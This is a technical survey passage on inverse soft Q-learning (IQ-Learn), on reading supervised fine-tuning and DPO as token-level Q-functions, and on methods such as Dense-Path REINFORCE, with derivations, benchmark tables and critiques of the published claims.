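If the learner can interact with the environment, half of each batch comes from its own experience, and the average of V(s) − γV(s′) includes both halves. With continuous actions, such as a robot's joint torques, the sum over actions is intractable, so a second network learns to approximate the softmax policy. Adapting existing soft Q-learning code takes fewer than 15 lines.

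After training, the softmax of Q gives the policy, and the reward for a step is Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Computing the reward requires the next state, from the environment or a model of it.

### Results in 2021

The main tests used simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each method received one demonstration and could interact with the simulator during training. The table gives average scores, including those of ValueDICE, a competing method that also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially.

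| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

Humanoid, a simulated human body, shows by far the largest gap. Behavioural cloning reached only 2,057 there even with ten demonstrations.

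Given 20 demonstrations and practice in the games, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Atari Pong against the expert's 21, and 320 on Breakout against 376. It beat the expert on Qbert (12,940 against 11,496) but fell well short on BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295). Without practice, it reached expert performance from a single thinned-out demonstration on Acrobot, a simple task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

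The experts in these tests were trained programs. The MuJoCo experts were trained with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, so the assumption that the demonstrator is approximately soft-optimal was true by construction. Human demonstrators may not satisfy this assumption.

### How a recovered reward can match the true one

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The data seem insufficient to determine the rewards this closely, because infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour.

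Part of the explanation is that the regulariser selects one reward from the family. To illustrate such a choice, we can hold the policy of the earlier two-token model fixed and choose the soft values that minimise the average squared reward. V is then 1.22 for the prompt, 0.70 after *a* and 0.31 after *b*. The rewards for both opening tokens and both tokens after *a* are within about 0.01 of zero. After *b*, the reward is 0.21 for *a* and −1.99 for *b*.

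Suppose the true reward is the one given entirely at the end. Token by token, the recovered reward has a correlation of only 0.44 with the true reward. But the recovered totals for whole responses differ from the true totals by a constant 1.22, so the correlation between totals is exactly 1.

The Hopper figure, which came from ten demonstrations, is also a correlation between episode totals. When episodes start from similar states and the discount is close to one, most of the ambiguity cancels in the sum. The expert was also good at the task, so almost any measure of how closely an episode resembles the expert's will rise with the true score. GAIL's rewards reached 0.90 on the same test, and even SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's, reached 0.72. IQ-Learn's correlations were lower on some other tasks, at 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong.

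The choice of regulariser is a convention, and a different regulariser selects a different reward. If it corresponds to the total variation distance instead of χ², the optimal reward is ½ for moves the expert makes more often than the learner and −½ for moves the learner makes more often. Garg and colleagues compared several divergences on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Three of them, including χ², led to similar scores although they imply different rewards, so we cannot infer from successful imitation which reward is right.

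Garg and colleagues note that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused in other environments. If the reward is computed as r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), adding γV(s′) back gives Q whatever the next state is. The same Q therefore solves the soft Bellman equation in any environment with the same states and actions, and the old policy stays optimal. If somebody swapped the wires to a robot's left and right motors, an agent retrained from scratch on this reward would learn to send the old commands and turn the wrong way, whereas one trained on the true reward would learn to switch them. Averaging the reward over next states avoids this exact result, but builds the old environment's transition probabilities into the reward.

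### Problems with stability

IQ-Learn's theory applies the penalty only to the expert's states and actions. For state-action pairs that the learner visits but the expert never does, the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E is infinite and the best reward falls without limit. This made training unstable in continuous tasks, so in practice Garg and colleagues also penalised rewards on the learner's steps.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what that change does. If the penalty weight c is split evenly between expert and learner, the best reward becomes

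r = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Apart from an entropy term, the objective is then equivalent to ordinary squared-error training of a Q-function in which every expert step has a target reward of 1/c and every learner step has a target of −1/c. This is close to SQIL's fixed rewards. The "learned" reward thus settles between two labels that record who made the move, and any relation to the task comes from the expert's skill at it.

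The extra penalty also undermines part of the derivation. Because the penalty depends on where the learner goes, the softmax of Q is no longer the exact best response. Al-Hafez and colleagues derived a correction, but it had little effect in their tests. Performance improved significantly when they gave the Q-values of expert steps a fixed target, though they justify this change only intuitively.

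They also found a problem with IQ-Learn setting the value to zero at the end of an episode. If the learner's steps have negative rewards, ending early can have a higher value than continuing. In a toy task with a region that ends the episode, IQ-Learn often failed to reach the goal, while a version that computed the final value from the target rewards succeeded. One of the two variants in IQ-Learn's original code also performed poorly on Walker, Hopper and a simulated Atlas robot, where falling ends an episode.

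Later tests have not all reproduced the Humanoid result. In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) ran the official IQ-Learn code on Humanoid with three and with ten demonstrations. IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and SQIL missed expert level both times. Their own method, which adjusts the target rewards during training and learns a distribution of returns instead of an average, reached expert level with three demonstrations. The comparison with three is less reliable than the one with ten, because they had to adapt the other methods' settings for three but kept the published settings for ten.

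### Planning with recovered rewards

A recovered reward is more useful if an agent can plan with it. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) combines IQ-Learn's loss with a learned model of how the environment changes. The agent simulates short sequences of actions, computes a reward from the Q-function for each step, and adds the value of the last state. With a simulated human-like hand, it twirled a pen in 73% of trials and held an object in 96%. IQ-Learn combined with soft actor-critic scored zero on both tasks.

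The recovered rewards also correlated better with the true ones, at 0.87 to 0.93 on four locomotion tasks, against 0.49 to 0.88 for IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn's 0.49 was for a hopping robot, though in a different benchmark from the one where it had reached 0.99. Li and colleagues found that the recovered rewards varied most where the true reward was high. They suggest this is because many equivalent rewards can produce the expert's behaviour.

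Training was still unstable on some tasks, where the Q-function distinguished the expert from the learner so well that the policy stopped improving. Penalizing steep changes in Q raised the success rate at picking up a cube from 51% to 79%.

### Guarantees without a recovered reward

A different line of work keeps IQ-Learn's comparison between expert and learner but changes the order in which the players move. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, show that without the entropy bonus and the reward penalty, IQ-Learn's objective equals the average of

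Q(s,a) − Q(s,π)

over the expert's steps, where Q(s,π) is the average value of the learner's actions. IQ-Learn solves for the policy first and then searches over Q. Moulin and colleagues call the resulting function of Q potentially "highly nonsmooth and difficult to optimize". This is compatible with the concavity proof, since a concave function can have sharp corners, and without the entropy bonus the smooth log-sum-exp turns into a maximum. In their view, this is why IQ-Learn depends so heavily on regularisation.

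The SPOIL algorithm first finds the candidate Q-function that best separates the expert from the current policy, then moves the policy a small step towards actions with high Q. If the candidates include the policy's true Q-function, the gap in performance between expert and learner is at most the largest separation any candidate achieves. This gives SPOIL a guarantee that IQ-Learn lacks. When Q-functions are linear in known features, the number of expert samples needed to come within ε of the expert's performance grows as 1/ε², however complicated the expert's policy is. For general Q-functions, it grows as 1/ε⁴, and finding the best Q may be computationally hard.

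On CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behavioural cloning. Moulin and colleagues expect cloning to do better when the expert's policy is simple and the environment is complex. Their guarantee is about the learner's performance. SPOIL's Q-functions only need to show where the learner differs from the expert, so they need not describe what the expert wants.

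### Stating the convention openly

For those who do want the reward, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the game altogether. It starts from the previous section's simplest reward, log π, which behavioural cloning alone can estimate. The user then states a convention that fixes the level of the reward in each state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

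Here μ is a chosen distribution over actions and g a chosen function of the state. Putting all of μ on one action and setting g to zero, for instance, says that doing nothing has no reward. One more equation then determines everything:

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from μ.

This is an ordinary problem of evaluating a fixed policy, μ, which a series of regressions can solve. The normalised reward is Q(s,a), minus the μ-average of Q in that state, plus g(s). In IQ-Learn, the normalisation depends on a penalty whose effect on the reward is hard to predict. Here the normalisation is explicit, and anyone who prefers a different one can repeat the second step without fitting the behaviour again.

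Rewards were hard to recover even when the normalisation convention was correct. In simulations designed to satisfy the convention, the correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.66 with 200 trajectories and 0.73 with 2,500.

The extra work is unnecessary if we only want to know which of two policies would earn more of the expert's reward from the same starting state, in the same environment and with the same discount. All rewards in the family give the same difference in return between the two policies, so log π is enough to compare them. The convention matters only if the environment or the discount changes, or if the reward itself is of interest.

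In those cases, more data can replace an assumption. The same work simulated a second sample of states and outcomes without actions, which is enough to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 such trajectories, the squared error of the recovered reward was 0.21, down from 0.44 with behaviour and a known zero-reward action.

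## Supervised fine-tuning as inverse soft Q-learning

Developers usually start turning a pretrained language model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each token of an example answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, with written answers in place of an expert's recorded actions. When the learner cannot interact with its environment, IQ-Learn's loss is the cloning loss plus a penalty on squared rewards, so it applies to text almost unchanged.

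### Next-token training with an extra penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss to minimise as

L = E_E[−log π(a|s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²].

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. V(s) + log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a), so the bracket is the reward that the logits imply, and the formula is the loss of Garg and colleagues with the weight c renamed λ. Wulfmeier and colleagues call the second term temporal-difference regularisation because it compares values at successive steps.

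The penalty is zero when the logit of each demonstrated token equals γ times the log-sum-exp of all the logits at the next position. Next-token training leaves the overall level of the logits at each position free, and the penalty ties these levels together. Without discounting, if the penalty were zero, V would fall by −log π at each token and reach zero at the end of the text, so V(prompt) would equal minus the log-probability of the whole answer.

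A single V(prompt) cannot satisfy this for several answers with different probabilities, so the penalty also changes the policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the examples contain them 90% and 10% of the time. Next-token training reproduces those frequencies. Minimising the penalised loss flattens them, much as an entropy bonus would, to 87% and 13% at λ = 0.1 and to 78% and 22% at λ = 0.5.

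Fine-tuning starts with the pretrained model's logits as Q-values. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the state value V can be "arbitrarily inaccurate" at this stage, but after a short warm-up on the plain next-token loss, training was stable without further precautions.

### Gains and costs

The experiments covered T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model. The T5 models summarised news articles and solved school maths problems. The PaLM 2 model solved the same maths problems, summarised Reddit posts and translated English into German.

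On T5, the penalty brought small gains in quality and larger gains in diversity, which Wulfmeier and colleagues measured by how little a model's outputs overlap. Adding an entropy bonus to next-token training instead reduced accuracy, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the larger models' news summaries. The penalty helped most where data were scarce. On the smallest subsets of the news data, plain training overfitted and got worse over time, while penalised training did not.

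The BLEU score for translation rose from 32.3 without the penalty to 34.8 at λ = 0.05, and every larger weight up to 1 gave a score between 33.7 and 35.7. Plain training was overfitting on this task too, and the exact weight hardly mattered, so the gain seems to come more from reduced overfitting than from estimating a reward well.

An update with the penalty took 4% longer than one without it on the smallest T5 model, 44% longer on the middle one and 31% longer on the largest. Training the model on text it generates itself adds much more time, since generating a batch took longer than updating on it. This training improved diversity but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy task in which an agent's moves sometimes go wrong. Training on the agent's own attempts raised its success rate by over 11% when it could return to its path after a mistake, but made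 no clear difference when it could not. Generating text resembles the second case, because the model cannot delete a token once it has written it.

They also added up the implied rewards Q(s,a) − γV(s′) over generated texts and compared the totals with standard quality scores. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Reddit summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. For models trained without the penalty, it was between −0.05 and 0.04. The higher figures come from a version that also applied the penalty to some of the model's own text, which was important for consistent correlations. The comparison is weaker evidence for the penalty than it appears, because the total for an unpenalised model includes a V(prompt) that training never fixed. A correlation near zero across many prompts therefore does not show that the model's log-probabilities are unrelated to quality.

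### Dropping the penalty

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead remove the reward regulariser and set the discount factor to one. They prove that IQ-Learn's objective is then exactly the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

Let s₀ be the prompt, s₁, s₂ and so on the text after each token, and s_H the finished text. The temperature is 1. The proof has five steps:

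1. Without a regulariser, IQ-Learn maximises J(Q) = E_E[Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1}))] − E[V(s₀)]. The sum is the expert's total reward according to Q, and V(s₀) is the most that any agent could earn from the prompt in reward and entropy bonus.
2. Adding and subtracting V(s_t) splits each term of the sum into Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t) and V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}).
3. The first part is log π(a_t|s_t), by the identity that links a softmax policy to its soft Q-function.
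4. Along an answer, the second parts add up to V(s₀) − V(s_H), because all the values in between cancel.
5. V(s_H) is zero by convention, and V(s₀) cancels against the last term of J. What remains is J(Q) = E_E[Σ log π(a_t|s_t)].

The proof is correct and covers the c = 0 case of the loss in the previous section. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already derived the next-token loss by matching the distribution of whole demonstrated answers. It also noted that matching state–action frequencies, rather than whole answers, reweights tokens by position.

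### What the equivalence leaves undetermined

Every soft value cancels in the proof, so the objective is the same whatever V is. In the earlier two-token model, the expert could receive its reward at each token, only at the end, or with V = 5 after an opening *a*. If the examples follow the model's own frequencies, all three rewards score −1.22, the average log-probability of an answer, and so does the reward with the smallest average square. Kang (2026) adds in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the regulariser's choice among these rewards depends on the form of the penalty and does not identify the expert's reward.

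Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning learns "an implicit, dense, token-level reward model". They rearrange the soft Bellman equation into

log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model, and describe log π_SFT as a shaped version of the task reward. Every compatible reward satisfies this equation, including one that is zero until the last token. Even if the examples came from a soft-optimal author whom the model copied perfectly, the division of reward among tokens would stay open, so the equivalence adds nothing to what the likelihood already contained.

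Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, had reached a similar conclusion by using the total variation distance to compare expert and learner. That distance requires bounded rewards, but log-probability ratios are unbounded. To read state values from the logits, they also assume that the unknown constants differ less between states than the values do. Their most useful finding is that the reference-model term in their derivation is a constant, so it does not keep the model near its starting point during fine-tuning. This finding does not depend on the logits being values. Wang and colleagues compensated with a lower learning rate, which in one case raised the win rate after later preference training from 15.6% to 21.5%.

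Li and colleagues offer a second theorem in support of the recovered reward. Let r̂(π) be the reward that best separates the expert from a learner with policy π, and let r* be the reward at the solution of the game. If the regulariser ψ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ, then

‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖,

with suitably matched measures of size on the two sides. An accurate policy would thus guarantee an accurate reward. But the equivalence with fine-tuning sets ψ to zero, so μ is zero and there is no bound. The two theorems apply to different objectives.

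The argument still fails when the penalty is restored. The proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution, and with a squared penalty this makes r* zero everywhere. The theorem therefore shows only that the inferred reward approaches zero as the learner approaches the expert.

### A reward from two checkpoints

The simplest reward for further training would be log π_SFT. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every additional token lowers the total. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the answer scores −22.3. Ending the text at once scores −6.9, even if the model gives that choice a probability of 0.001. An agent trained on this reward can therefore increase its reward by writing shorter answers.

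The entropy bonus would make up for this cost on average, but an agent trained without it wants the single most likely answer.

Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under an earlier version of the same model, saved when fine-tuning had used half of the examples:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s).

Most routine tokens have similar probabilities under both versions, so they add almost nothing to the reward, and long answers no longer score lower just for being long. The average reward per token in text sampled from π_SFT is the KL divergence between the two versions, which is never negative, so the correction may even favor longer answers slightly.

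The sum of r̂ over an answer measures how much more likely the answer became during the second half of training. That change may reflect better reasoning, but also tone, formatting and memorised details. If the model saw each example once, it saw half of the example answers after the checkpoint, so the reward on those prompts partly reflects which answers it had just seen.

Li and colleagues illustrate the reward with a question about overtime pay. They changed a multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward while the rewards of the surrounding tokens hardly changed. The result is encouraging, but the wrong digit may also be unlikely under the fine-tuned model alone, so the example does not show what the checkpoint contributes.

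They also prove that training on r̂ is safe if r̂ is accurate enough. The gain in true reward is at least the gain in r̂ minus 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum length. At their limit of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 would subtract about 20 from the guaranteed gain.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues use r̂ in a training method that they call Dense-Path REINFORCE, after a basic policy-gradient algorithm:

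1. Fine-tune the base model, save the halfway checkpoint, and freeze both versions.
2. Let a copy of the final version answer each prompt.
3. Compute r̂ for every token of the answer.
4. Add up the rewards from each token to the end, and raise or lower that token's log-probability in proportion to the sum.

The method uses no separate network to estimate values. Subtracting any function of the current text from the sum in step 4 leaves the average update unchanged, because the function has the same value whichever token comes next. The V terms that separate log π_SFT from a compatible reward change the sum only by such a function, so they don't affect the average update either.

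The update continues the change from the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose that between the checkpoint and the end, one token's probability rose from 20% to 30%, another's fell from 60% to 50%, and a third's stayed at 20%. Their rewards are 0.41, −0.18 and 0. With a KL penalty of weight 1 for departing from the final model, the best new probabilities are 42%, 39% and 19%. As the weight approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%. Li and colleagues set the weight to 0.00001, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

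The tests used four pretrained models and 100,000 prompts and answers from the Open-Orca dataset, whose answers come partly from other language models. The reinforcement step used the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each method's answer to the fine-tuned model's, with ties counted as half. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that also learn from demonstrations and the model's own text. "Reward at end" uses the same total reward as the new method but gives it all at the last token, and "No checkpoint" uses log π_SFT alone.

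| Base model | SPIN | GSIL | Reward at end | Dense-Path REINFORCE | No checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 46.6 | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.6 |

The new method also had the highest win rates on two other sets of prompts, at 55% to 63% on Arena-Hard and 59% to 67% on LIMA. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it improved on fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The intermediate checkpoint worked best when taken about halfway through training. An earlier checkpoint made the rewards noisier, and a later one left too little difference to learn from.

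The last column is the most informative for the soft Q interpretation because it shows the results of training on log π_SFT alone, the reward in the equivalence theorem. This training beat the fine-tuned model in only one of twelve comparisons. The improvement depends on the checkpoint, which does not appear in the theorem.

The gains over "Reward at end" also do not show that the token rewards contain extra information. When the model chooses a token, the rewards for earlier tokens are already fixed, so leaving them out of the sum makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. This is a good practical reason to spread the reward out, especially given the 14-point difference on Mistral.

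Li and colleagues also tried adding V(s) − V(s′), computed from the logits, to log π_SFT. They prove that this gives the same average update as log π_SFT alone, yet it won 58.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons on LLaMA, while log π_SFT alone won 49.8%. The difference must come from noise or details of the training procedure, so we should be careful about attributing small differences in these tables to the theory.

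### The same reward in robotics

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) had earlier used a similar reward in robotics. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, they first clone an expert and then use α log(π/p) as the reward for reinforcement learning, where π is the cloned policy and p is a uniform policy. In states from the demonstrations, the expert's actions should have positive rewards and other actions negative ones. In other states, the cloned policy should fall back to p, so that the reward is zero and the robot is encouraged to return to familiar states. Watson and colleagues designed their networks to behave this way. Nothing guarantees that two checkpoints of a language model will agree on unfamiliar text, so their ratio there could take any value.

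Practice also gives a robot information that the demonstrations lack, such as where a badly aimed movement leads. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward to help fine-tune π-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, which then succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks. On a real robot, it learned a task with less than 30 minutes of practice. For a language model, by contrast, the text that results from adding a token is known in advance, so practice provides new samples to score but no new information about the consequences of the model's actions.

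A reward learned from demonstrations can still be useful for text, but its usefulness has to be tested outside the training that produced it. *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains a reward model adversarially on demonstrations of reasoning, then uses it to choose among sampled answers. This improved results by up to 17.4 percentage points for the same number of samples, and the reward also transferred to other tasks and base models.

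## Preference-trained language models as token-level Q-functions

Preference comparisons record which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better, information that demonstrations lack. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on these choices and then train the language model to produce high-reward responses under a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues argued that the logits of a DPO model are soft Q-values for a reward that fits human preferences.

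### From comparisons to a loss

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If R(y) is the total reward of response y, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

P = σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 2.30 gives odds of ten to one.

To eliminate R, treat the whole response as a single action. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is then π_ref(y) exp((R(y) − V)/β), which rearranges to

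R(y) = V(prompt) + β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Computing V(prompt) would require a sum over every possible response. But both responses answer the same prompt, so V cancels when we take the difference of their rewards. With y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the rejected one, DPO minimises the average of

L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Training increases the gap in implicit reward between the preferred response and the rejected one.

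The result depends on human preferences following the Bradley–Terry formula. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) tested DPO on a toy problem with three options worth 2.5, 2 and 1, where the better option won every comparison. Under Bradley–Terry, an option that is better by 0.5 should still lose 38% of the time. DPO converged to the wrong policy, while methods that used the rewards directly found the right one.

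### The token-level derivation

Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss again from the token-level decision process:

1. With the reference model included in the reward, the soft Bellman equation is Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′), and V is zero once the response has ended.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V(s′).
3. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log π(a|s), this becomes r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s′).
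4. Along a response, each V(s′) cancels the V(s) of the next token, which leaves total reward = V(prompt) + Σ β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

V(prompt) again cancels between two responses. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the token-level derivation gives the same training loss as before.

A lemma in the same paper proves that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one. Garg and colleagues needed a discount factor below one for this. The proof here relies instead on the facts that each token determines the next state, no earlier state recurs, and finished texts have no future value. If two rewards differ, then working backwards from the ends of the texts, there is a first token where they differ. All later rewards agree, so V(s′) is the same for both, and their Q-values must differ at that token. Conversely, step 2 turns any Q-function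 into a reward.

The main theorem is that every reward is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref), meaning that the two differ only by reward shaping and so imply the same preferences.

Every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, even before it is trained on comparisons. Comparisons add information about which responses to a prompt people rate higher, and DPO encodes this information in the log-ratios between the trained and reference models, summed over each response's tokens. These sums can mispredict new comparisons, so the claim that they represent human preferences is testable. DPO does not determine the constant that can be added to all the Q-values at each state, because its loss depends only on the policy.

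### Credit for single tokens

Rafailov and colleagues see DPO as a form of credit assignment, which means working out which tokens deserve credit or blame for a response. The earlier two-token model helps to show whether comparisons of whole responses can identify those tokens. It is again the reference model, with β = 1, and the total reward is 2.30 for *bb* and zero for every other response. With unlimited comparisons, DPO would reach the probabilities below. The last two columns show two ways to assign token-level rewards that add up to these totals.

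| Text so far | Next token | Reference probability | Probability after DPO | Log-ratio | Reward at the end | Reward moved forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | *a* | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| (empty) | *b* | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.30 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | *b* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | *a* | 0.90 | 0.47 | −0.64 | 0 | −2.30 |
| *b* | *b* | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 2.30 | 0 |

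One annotator likes the final *b*, while the other likes the opening *b* and dislikes an *a* that follows it. Both make the same choices between whole responses, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them, and the log-ratios match neither annotator's reward.

Comparisons that fix every response's total reward, up to the prompt constant, still fix the policy and therefore every token's log-ratio. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a recursive formula for these log-ratios when all the reward arrives at the end. The value of a partial response is β times the log of the average of exp(R/β) over completions sampled from the reference model, and β times a token's log-ratio is the change in this value when the token is added. Opening with *b* raises the chance that the reference model will finish with *bb* from 4% to 10%. This raises the value from 0.31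 to 0.64, so β times the log-ratio of *b* is 0.33.

DPO's token scores therefore measure whether a token improved the response's prospects, which may differ from whether the annotator liked the token. The change in prospects is arguably more useful for training, but it depends on the reference model. A sound first step can score badly if the reference model usually gets the second step wrong, particularly when β is large.

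Real datasets are limited, and two long responses to a prompt often diverge within a few words, so a dataset may contain no other response that shares their later text. The loss then depends only on two sums, one for each response, and training can make the rejected response less likely by lowering the probability of any of its tokens. Whether it lowers the probability of the token that made the response worse depends on how the network generalises across prompts. If a kind of error recurs in many rejected responses whose other words vary, making that error less likely reduces the loss across more of them than making the other words less likely, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network will learn to do this.

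Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit assignment in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model that they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, somebody had asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that it gave the offer as $250,000 and described the entry-level job as a management position. The token scores changed noticeably at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. Scores also stood out for two other errors, "busted knee" in the summary of a post about shin splints and "iPhone" in the summary of one about video cameras.

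The score subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so DPO must have changed the probabilities of these words. Being surprising would not be enough to give them their scores. Three examples are too few to estimate how often the scores are wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a worse result on a school maths problem, where DPO gave high scores to line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution, but not to important amounts such as "$7" and "$133".

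### Searching for likely text

Some programs improve a model's output by searching for a continuation with a high reward, using a separately trained value function to judge unfinished text. For a soft-optimal policy, the separate function is unnecessary. Summing step 3 over the next few tokens gives

Σ (r + β log π_ref) + V(last state) = V(first state) + Σ β log π.

The first state is fixed, so the continuation with the highest reward and future value is the most likely one. Beam search, a standard way to look for it, keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial texts, or beams, and extends them all at each step.

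Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 256 new Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging each summary against the one people had preferred. For DPO models trained with three values of β, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam, similar to the gains others had reported from search with a separate value function. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a stronger search finds more of the errors in a learned reward.

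The gain is encouraging, but the equation holds for every language model and its own compatible reward. We cannot tell how much of the gain came from the preferences without running the same search on the reference model. The growing length also needs explaining, because log-probability alone favours short texts.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of preferred responses often falls, while that of rejected responses falls further. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two.

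Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with an identity. Averaged over responses that the reference model itself would write,

E_ref[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the two models differ. In the table above, the average is −0.22, because the reference model writes one of the three unrewarded responses 96% of the time and all three become less likely. Developers usually create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own writing, so on average they should become less likely too. This is consistent with the Reddit experiment, where preferred and rejected responses both became less likely when fine-tuning came first. Without fine-tuning, there was no clear trend, and the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

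This explanation does not need soft Q-functions, since the identity holds for any two models. The identity also constrains only an average. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that the probability of preferred responses can fall even with a single prompt and one-token responses, where other tokens could have lost probability instead. The paper calls the fall benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls for both preferred and rejected responses on test data as well.

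When both responses in a comparison lose probability, other responses must gain it. The implicit rewards of these other responses rise even though no annotator has judged them, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a DPO model as a general measure of quality.

### Using the token scores

If the scores are informative, they should help train other models. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with DPO and used its log-ratios to score the tokens in a preference dataset. They then trained larger models on only the top-scoring 30% of tokens in preferred responses and the bottom 30% in rejected ones. Their derivation assumes that a response's reward is a sum of token rewards, which is harmless because the last token can always receive the full amount.

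On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the method had the highest win rate for all five models tested. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved from 12.0% to 15.5%, compared with 13.5% with DPO. The method also used a different loss, so this comparison alone does not show that the token scores were good. Yang and colleagues got better evidence by changing the scorer. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a scorer with 1.4 billion parameters gave a win rate 9 percentage points higher than one with 70 million. A scorer trained on less than 40% of the data left the smallest chat model worse than before. The method was also less reliable in maths and coding, perhaps because skipping tokens breaks up the reasoning.

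Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used log-ratios to score the steps of mathematical solutions. They prove that the sum of β log(π/π_ref) up to any point equals

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where r is the log-ratio score of the finished response and the average is over the reference model's ways of finishing it. The result lies between the average and the maximum of r over those endings.

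The proof works for any two language models and any training loss, so it guarantees only that a model's score for a partial solution agrees with its own scores for complete solutions. Experiments are needed to determine whether either kind of score agrees with the correct answer.

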